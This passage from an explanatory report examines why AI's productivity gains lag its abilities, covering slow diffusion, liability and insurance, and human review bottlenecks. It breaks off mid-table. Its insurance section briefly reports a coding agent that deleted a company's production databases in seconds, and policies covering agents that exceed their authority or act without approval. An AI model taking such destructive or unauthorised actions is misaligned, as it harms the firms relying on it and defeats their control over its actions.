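David also explained why productivity growth should peak late. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction s, and a share f of production uses it. If the old method's cost is 1, average cost is now 1 − sf. If the method spreads along a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, f rises fastest at 50%. Productivity grows fastest slightly after that point, because each further saving is larger relative to a cost that has already fallen. For a method that saves 30%, growth peaks when about 54% of production uses it.

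By that standard, AI is still at an early stage. Most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI, but the standard is the share of work that uses it, and their use was shallow. David cautioned, however, that the comparison showed only that people in 1990 had been too quick to give up on computers. It couldn't show whether or when a productivity surge would come.

### The productivity J-curve

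Reorganising a firm can make its productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose the wholesaler has 100 employees and takes five of them off their usual work for a year to clean up records and redesign the quoting process. If sales fall by 5% while the payroll stays the same, measured productivity also falls by 5%. The improved records and process are valuable, but the firm hasn't sold them, so the national accounts don't count them as output. The next year the five return to their old work, and the new process lifts sales to 8% above the original level. Measured productivity rises by nearly 14%, which overstates the year's progress because the firm is now benefiting from the previous year's uncounted work.

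Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a model of this effect for whole economies. They call such unrecorded assets intangible capital, which includes new processes, business models and skills. In simplified form,

measured growth = true growth − i × (growth of intangible investment) + k × (growth of intangible capital),

where i is intangible investment as a share of measured output and k is the share of income that existing intangible capital earns. Early on, investment grows quickly and there is little capital, so measured growth is too low. If i is 2% and investment grows by half in a year, the second term takes a full percentage point off measured growth. Later, investment levels off while the capital keeps growing. If k is 5% and the capital grows by 10% a year, the last term adds half a point.

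Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to research, software and computer hardware in the United States. They found that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. This is a meaningful correction, but an AI effect of that size would not turn ordinary productivity growth into a boom. In 2018 they judged AI's effect on the figures to be small but growing.

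The J-curve can hide AI's benefits only at firms that are making such investments. A company whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot a question has built no new process, so its flat productivity figures are probably accurate. The survey by Baslandze and colleagues fits the J-curve better because it found a gap between perceived and measured gains. The measured gains came mainly from improvements linked to innovation and demand, not from more equipment per worker.

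### The case for slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies this history to AI. It distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms and occupations. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, developing a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. In a World Bank talk on the essay, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organisations and institutions.

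Some of these stages can move faster than others. A developer can release a new model every few months, but a law firm can't change its staffing and fees that often. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly. As an extreme example of delay, they cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

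*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated the argument in September 2025. It predicted that 2027 would be much like 2025 and argued that people confuse access to AI with its diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to only 12% in 2024.

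Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, since they never predicted that AI progress would stall. That is fair, so the mathematical results of autumn 2026 don't count against them. Evidence against them would have to show firms reorganising much faster than they did for earlier technologies.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

A factory owner had to buy motors and rearrange a building, but most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. Firms can also get AI through updates to software they already use. Gartner expected 40% of business software to include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

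One of their examples suggests that "slightly" may be too weak. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to reasoning automatically. But an update like this can't change the wholesaler's approval rule, and an agent built into its email program may not have access to the price list in another company's software.

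AI can also do some of the integration work, such as matching duplicate records and writing the code that connects two systems. This could be a big advantage over electricity, since a motor couldn't help redesign a factory. AI helps less with deciding what the new process should be. Brian Elliott, an executive at the workplace consultancy Charter, told Axios that AI had sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

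New firms can avoid much of the problem. A new wholesaler could start with one clean customer list and design its approval rules around agents. Established firms can keep an old layout for a very long time, and Devine notes that some older factories were still using motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s. If new firms grow quickly enough, AI can spread through an industry without every old firm having to change, but the new firms would still have to win customers. Being small doesn't ensure that a firm adopts AI early, since Baslandze and colleagues found that many smaller firms were only beginning to invest in it.

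The blogger oliviahelens raises a more general objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepting that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The logic is sound, because a slow start is compatible with a sudden acceleration later, but it gives no reason to expect one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis might be wrong, and say that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

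### What firms and AI companies did in 2026

McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. A delay between deploying agents and seeing a financial effect would produce this pattern, but so would agents that aren't worth their cost.

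The executives in Peck's November report mostly described a delay. Employees said that AI made them more productive, but their companies saw little result, and several executives thought they might have to redesign entire workflows. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Some of Peck's other sources have a financial interest in saying that companies must change. Rob Hornby, who helps run AlixPartners, a consultancy that sells corporate transformations, said that almost every company in the world needs a substantial one.

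Peck also cites the economist Torsten Slok, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at the large US companies in the S&P 500, excluding the seven biggest technology firms. He concluded that AI had produced "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector. Flat margins alone wouldn't prove this, because competing firms can pass savings on to customers through lower prices. Under the J-curve, results would also be weak while firms are still investing.

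Programming is the main exception, and Peck reports little doubt that AI has changed how software engineers work. Integration was unusually easy because the code was already in digital files. But programming is also one of the things models do best, so it can't show how much of its difference from other work is due to easier integration.

AI companies now spend heavily on integration themselves. Nuthalapati reports that in May 2026 OpenAI launched a company, backed by more than $4 billion, whose engineers work inside customers' businesses until the AI functions in daily use. Days earlier, Anthropic had announced a similar company for mid-sized businesses that lack the technical staff to do this. The approach began at the software company Palantir, which calls such staff forward-deployed engineers. These engineers connect the model to the customer's data and learn how the customer's employees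 really work.

These investments are good evidence that AI sellers see integration as a serious obstacle. They also show how labour-intensive it is. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, $4 billion pays for 10,000 years of work, enough for about 4,000 projects that each take five engineers six months. Those projects could transform many large companies, but they would reach only a small part of the economy unless the engineers turn what they learn into products that other firms can install themselves.

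Nuthalapati, who runs an AI business, goes further and blames failed projects on firms' lack of preparation. He cites Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear results and weak controls, and notes that these reasons don't include the AI itself. But a model that often makes mistakes would also produce unclear results and raise the cost of checking, so the forecast doesn't rule out the models as a cause.

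### How much better models can shorten the delay

Suppose the wholesaler's project takes 18 months, with eight spent on cleaning and connecting data and ten on permissions, redesign, training and measurement. If better models speed up the data work fourfold, the project takes 12 months. Even if they eliminate the data work, the project still takes ten. More reliable models would also shorten some of the remaining work, because a firm can grant permissions sooner to an agent that rarely makes mistakes. But employees would still have to agree on a new way of working and learn it.

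The delay should be longer for a whole economy than for one project, since many firms will wait to see what succeeds elsewhere. Electricity's productivity surge came 16 years after 1903. The same delay, counted from the capable coding agents of late 2025, would put AI's surge in the early 2040s. But AI needs no new buildings and can do part of its own integration, so a delay of five to ten years seems more likely, although there is little evidence for any particular number.

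McKinsey's next surveys should help show whether the gains from AI are delayed or missing. If integration is the main obstacle, many of the firms that began scaling agents in the year to August 2026 should report an effect on earnings by 2028. If the share of firms reporting one is still about 37% by then, the agents probably weren't doing enough useful work.

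## Liability, licensing and the cost of checking

Once the wholesaler has cleaned up its records and redesigned its quoting process, it still has to decide whether the AI agent may send quotes on its own. A mistake in an olympiad only loses the contestant points, but if the agent leaves a zero off a price, the customer may hold the wholesaler to that price. A firm may therefore decide not to use a model for a job even if it errs less often than a person, because somebody still has to answer for its errors.

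### When delegation pays

A firm gains by handing a task to AI when

saving > checking cost + (error rate × share of errors missed × loss per error).

The saving from using AI on a task is what a person would cost minus what the AI costs to run. Suppose the saving is $50 per task, checking costs $15, the AI errs on 5% of tasks, and the checker misses 20% of the errors. One task in a hundred then goes out with an undetected error. If each such error costs $2,000, the expected loss is $20 per task. Checking and expected losses then total $35, which is less than the saving, so delegation pays. If each error costs $10,000, the total is $115, and the firm should keep the person.

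The firm could also skip the check, in which case every error gets through and the expected cost is 5% of the loss. With these invented numbers, the best choice depends on the size of the loss:

| Loss per error | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below $375 | Delegate without checking |
| $375 to $3,500 | Delegate and check |
| Above $3,500 | Keep the person |

This calculation leaves out the employee's own errors. If an employee makes undetected errors in 2% of tasks, at $10,000 each, those errors already cost the firm an average of $200 per task. Adding that $200 to the saving from delegation brings it to $250, which makes delegation easily profitable.

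But suppose an insured outside professional does the work. Her undetected errors also cost an average of $200 per task, which her insurer pays. The AI's undetected errors cost an average of $100, but the firm would have to pay for them itself unless the AI's seller accepted liability. It therefore makes sense for the firm to keep the professional, even though she makes twice as many undetected errors.

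### The company answers for its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline refused the refund because its policy, published on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

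A loss of that size is unlikely to keep AI out of customer service. If a chatbot saves $5 per conversation and nobody checks its answers, it pays for itself as long as fewer than about one conversation in 160 ends in such a payout. The principle matters more where a wrong answer could harm someone's health or make them lose their home. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), under the opposite principle AI would be cheaper than writers, lawyers or doctors and would also free employers from responsibility for mistakes.

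### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers keep citing them. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

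These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases led to a recorded professional sanction. Where the database gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000.

Some penalties are much worse. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he later filed more false ones. The judge ruled against his client by default judgment and in October 2026 ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

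Sanctions haven't stopped lawyers from delegating research to AI. A small chance of a $3,000 penalty may seem preferable to hours of checking, especially to a lawyer who underestimates the error rate or whose client will bear most of the loss. Sanctions do keep a lawyer responsible for the final check, which is still necessary even with specialised tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article reporting error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real sources before answering.

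Software could do much of this checking at low cost. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were nonexistent cases and 20% were false quotations. A program with access to a complete case database could catch both kinds, and Charlotin has built a reference checker. Another 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and somebody has to read the cases to notice them. Such errors are probably undercounted because they are harder for courts to spot.

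### Insurers

Insurance can limit what an error costs a firm. In the earlier example, a policy that covers losses above $2,000 would cut the firm's loss from $10,000 to $2,000. Ignoring the premium, delegating the work to AI would then save money. If the insurer stopped covering AI errors, the firm would face the full $10,000 and should go back to using a person, even though the AI was just as accurate as before.

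US insurers have begun preparing such exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, reviewed insurers' filings with state regulators. Trades Coverage found no exclusions for generative AI in mid-2025 and 4,078 state-level records of them by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The broadest standard form excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a claim that the estimate contributed to.

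These records count regulatory filings, so they don't show how many firms have lost cover. In Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said she didn't yet know how broad each insurer's exclusions would be. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, the insurer AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In November 2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited. Exclusions therefore can't explain much of the gap between AI's abilities and its use up to 2026, though they could slow adoption over the next few years.

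Even without an exclusion, removing the human can make it unclear whether insurance will pay. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents a detail in a patient's record. If a doctor reads the note and misses the error, malpractice insurance should pay. If the note feeds straight into a prescription, it is less clear that the policy applies. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026. Insurers usually write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss, but no intruder was involved in this case.

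Insurers also have little claims history to base prices on, and AI errors may not be independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million error. If different employees cause the errors, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. If all the firms use one model and a faulty update affects them together, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then $10 billion at once. The average loss is the same, but the second risk could bankrupt the insurer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

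Some insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover for AI errors, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell plans to offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. AI cover can be limited. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million cyber policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. The named-model restriction is awkward for firms that change models every few months.

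Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says liability has held back AI at larger firms (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, 2026). He may be right, but his company insures AI, and some people in the industry call such warnings overblown.

### Rules that require a person

Some rules require a person, however accurate the AI is. In many places, only licensed professionals may prescribe certain medicines, approve the design of a bridge or represent a client in court. A model can't get a licence by passing the required exams, because licences go to people, who can lose the right to practise.

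A required signature has a similar effect. In US federal courts, the lawyer who signs a filing answers for its contents. The judge in the trademark case did not object to AI-assisted research, but held that lawyers must read the cases they cite. The American Bar Association's guidance is more flexible, with the amount of verification depending on "the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill. Better tools could therefore reduce the checking required without any change in the law, but a lawyer would still have to sign.

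The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties therefore can't have caused the gap directly, though some firms may have prepared for the original date.

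Article 14 generally requires that human oversight be possible, but it doesn't require a person to approve every output. For certain biometric identifications, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers this disproportionate. Most office work, including the wholesaler's quotes, falls outside the high-risk fields.

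### Protection for the public or for the profession

People can see these rules as a safeguard against failures that tests miss, or as protection for licence holders that will remain after it has stopped serving its purpose. Which view is right depends largely on how often errors occur, how much harm they do and whether the human check catches them.

In the example with a $10,000 loss, a $15 check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile only if the AI errs more than about once in 530 tasks. Below that rate, a legal duty to check costs more than it saves. To show with 95% confidence that the AI errs less often than that, a firm would need about 1,600 tasks in a row without an error, which a busy quoting agent could complete in weeks. If an error costs $1 million, the check stays worthwhile until the AI errs less than once in 53,000 tasks. Showing that would take about 160,000 tasks in a row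 without an error, and no hospital will treat that many patients with an unusual tumour.

The protective reading is therefore more convincing for rare decisions with grave consequences, and the sceptical one for frequent, low-stakes decisions that can be reversed. Rules that ignore accuracy treat both kinds of decision the same way.

Both readings are weaker if the overseer just approves whatever the machine produces. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on developers, the law doesn't adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance, and that its awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An overseer who rarely disagrees with the AI costs almost as much as a careful one but prevents far fewer errors.

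### How driverless cars lost their drivers

Driverless taxis show how regulators can let a company remove the human. California began offering permits to test cars without a driver in 2018. A permit requires at least $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and the state can withdraw it. In August 2023 California allowed Waymo, a sister company of Google, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

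By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and in early 2026 the company was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week. Waymo calculates that over those 127 million miles its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same cities. An earlier comparison by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would typically have had 78 and 26. Waymo has an interest in these results, but US companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of the data.

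Even Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to compare death rates reliably, because US traffic kills only a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. A low average crash rate can also hide specific faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Regulators can also withdraw permission to operate, as California did in October 2023 when it suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

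A good record for driverless taxis in one state doesn't change the law in another. In February 2026 New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow them outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature.

Driving was unusually easy to assess because regulators already knew roughly how often people crash. Nobody has comparable figures for how often accountants or lawyers make mistakes that go unnoticed. Without such figures, an AI company can't easily show that its product is safer than the professional it would replace.

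### What accuracy can change

Better models reduce the part of the cost that comes from errors. In the example with a $10,000 loss, delegation starts to pay once the error rate falls from 5% to below 1.75%. It would also pay at a 5% error rate if the checker missed fewer than 7% of errors. Both targets are much harder to reach on long tasks, where errors accumulate. Rarer errors may also make checkers careless. If the AI errs 1.75% of the time but the checker misses half the errors, the total cost is about $103, twice the saving.

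As AI becomes more accurate, insurance should follow after perhaps a few years, since insurers need claims data and many policies come up for renewal only once a year. Licences, required signatures and the EU's oversight duties will remain until legislators or professional bodies change them, even if models improve. In California, five years passed between the first permits for driverless tests and Waymo's round-the-clock paid service across San Francisco.

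Many firms can limit the loss themselves without waiting for any of this. With the numbers above, the wholesaler could let its agent handle quotes on which a mistake would cost less than $3,500, have an employee quickly check each one, and leave the rest to staff.

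## Human work as the bottleneck

If an employee has to check every quote, the wholesaler can send quotes only as fast as she checks them, however quickly the agent writes them. Her checking is the bottleneck, the step that limits total output. When AI does most of a process and people do the rest, the human part usually becomes the bottleneck, so even a huge improvement in the AI's part may add little to the firm's output.

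### Amdahl's formula

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967, about computers with several processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share, so the remaining parts set a limit. Let s be the share of the original time that goes into the improvable part, and let a be the factor by which that part speeds up. The whole job speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a).

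Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler spends 60% of her time writing quotes and 40% talking to customers and suppliers. AI makes the writing ten times as fast, so s = 0.6 and a = 10. A job that took 100 minutes now takes 40 minutes of talking and 6 of writing, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the job would still take 40 minutes, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5.

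A model that wrote quotes a hundred times as fast would therefore be barely more useful than one that wrote them ten times as fast. The wholesaler would gain more if the slower model also did half of the talking, also ten times as fast. The overall speed-up would then rise to 3.6.

The formula can overstate the benefit of AI because it holds the human part of the job constant. If the clerk needs ten minutes to check each AI-written quote, the job takes 56 minutes and the speed-up falls to 1.8.

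### What the elasticity of substitution does

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole firms and economies. Tasks are complements when doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. For example, baking ten times as many loaves is of little use to a bakery that still has only one delivery van.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use a production function in which σ is the same whatever the quantities, called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function. With equally important tasks whose outputs are Y₁, Y₂ and so on, total output is

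Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is close to zero, only the scarcest task limits output. As σ rises towards 1, an abundance of one task makes up for more of the shortage in another. At 1 or above, an unlimited amount of a single task is enough for unlimited output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the term "weak links" for tasks in an economy where σ is below 1, because the scarcest task then puts a ceiling on total output. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies their formula to three cases:

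| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all paid labour (a third of GDP) | 95% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive machines in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. At σ = 0.75, the same machines would more than triple output. The argument for small gains therefore depends heavily on σ being low.

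There is reasonable evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have risen.

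Their calculation leaves out whatever the displaced workers would produce in new jobs. When workers do move, the result is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

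The bottleneck also slows growth. Suppose 11 people make goods, 11 provide care, and customers always want the two in equal amounts. If goods workers become ten times as productive, two of them can supply the goods while 20 people provide care, and total output rises by about 80%. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%, because few people still work in the part of the economy that is improving.

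### Why the last human task becomes more valuable

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which the quality of each task in a job is multiplied together, so one badly done task can spoil the whole result. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas gives everyday examples in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, such as a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

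Suppose a product needs ten tasks, and its value depends on the quality of each multiplied together. If people do every task at 90% quality, the product has only 35% of its full value. If machines do nine of the tasks perfectly and a person still does the tenth at 90%, it has 90%. Improving the tenth task from 90% to 95% would add about two percentage points before automation and five afterwards, so the worker's skill becomes more valuable.

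*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. Her income can rise under partial automation, since each machine increases the value of the tasks she still does. In this model, a worker's labor may be most valuable shortly before a machine takes over her last task.

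Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if machines improve smoothly. Suppose a product with two tasks sells for $1,000 when both are done perfectly. People do each task at 70% quality, and the qualities multiply, so the firm gets $490. A perfect machine for either task adds $260 to the cost of each product. One machine would raise the product's value by only $210, and two would raise it by $510 but cost $520, so the firm automates neither task. If the cost per machine falls to $250, one machine still loses money but two are profitable. A fall of about 4% in the cost of machines therefore moves the firm from no automation to full automation.

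Measures of a job's exposure to AI usually add up the tasks that AI could do. According to Gans and Goldfarb, such measures overstate job losses when the tasks are complements. Their result is theoretical, but the payroll data on young software developers show that some workers in exposed jobs have already lost out. Both could be true if AI takes over the tasks that firms used to give to beginners and makes experienced staff more valuable.

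### More code than software

Software is the best test of the bottleneck argument because integration is easiest there. Developers save their changes in batches called commits. They then ask to add the changes to the project by submitting a pull request, which other developers normally review. Finally, the project publishes a release, a numbered version for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect at each of these stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for two kinds of tool:

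| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises as they work |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Adding autonomous agents brought the combined effect to 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues find that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. At that elasticity, if a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, doubling the code raises that output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

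The elasticity estimate comes from the shrinking gains themselves, so it isn't independent proof that people are the bottleneck. Releases might also grow slowly without a human bottleneck, because a developer who finishes three features in a week instead of one may still publish a single new version with more in it. The effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, so some of the extra work may not have reached users yet.

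Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data can't show whether the extra apps were poor or people take time to discover good ones. If users' attention is the limit, faster programming won't remove it. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where attention should matter less.

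### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

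In the tenth month, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and removed company-wide trends, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience with the tools.

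The extra pull requests seem to have contained real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number of pull requests. But by the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. If AI had been doing nearly all the work, output should have risen far more than twofold.

The strain fell on reviewing. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by relying less on people. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the typical reviewer still commented on about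 three a month.

The company lowered its standard of review, and so far it has no clear sign of harm. If it had kept the old standard, it would have merged less, and the human bottleneck would have appeared in its output figures. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes after the standard fell, and fixes didn't follow AI-written changes unusually often. But these crude measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. METR's maintainers, after all, would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests.

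Open-source projects have relaxed their checks as well. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little previous ownership of the code would normally get the most careful review, but they got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### Inside OpenAI

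Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each merged pull request, and Epoch added up the estimated hours for each contributor's working days. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of those days, up from 2% a year earlier.

No engineer could have done that much by hand in a day, so AI made some days far more productive. But on three quarters of the days, the merged work would have taken an estimated total of less than 12 hours by hand. Epoch treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. For a typical pull request, the highest model estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Contributors may also have done work that didn't appear in the merged code.

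According to OpenAI's September report, by mid-August 2026 agents across its research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. But high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. People also had to step in during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

How much these interventions limit the research depends on how long they take, which the report doesn't say. If a researcher spends half an hour explaining a six-hour task, correcting the work and reading the results, agents could make her at most 12 times as productive at such tasks. If she spends three hours, they could at most double her productivity. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, much as care does in the Baumol example. OpenAI also names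 computing power as a constraint, so human work won't always be the bottleneck.

### Ways around the bottleneck

One reply is that AI can also take over the work still done by people. Each generation of coding tools has reached a later stage of production. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, only helped people write lines of code, while the autonomous agents of 2025 could submit pull requests. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, the work of these agents added 72% to developers' pull requests but only 34% to their commits. When a tool works at a later stage, fewer human stages remain after it, so more of its gain should reach users.

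OpenAI gives a small example of a human bottleneck that disappeared. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents got good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

A firm can also reorganise the work around the bottleneck. It can move people there, since programmers who write less code have more time to review it. It can also have reviewers read only the riskiest changes. Reading the riskiest fifth, for example, would let a reviewer cover five times as many, provided somebody can tell which ones are risky. The software company's results suggest that old systems make all this harder. AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern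 technology, which may explain part of the difference.

Neither reply works where the law requires a person's signature or where some customers want to deal with a person. In the second case, a firm that removes the person has a worse product, no matter how little it costs to make.

### Slow gains followed by fast ones

Amdahl's formula shows why progress can look disappointing until late in the process. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a tenth of the time, and AI does any step it has mastered a hundred times as fast as a person:

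| Steps that AI does | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
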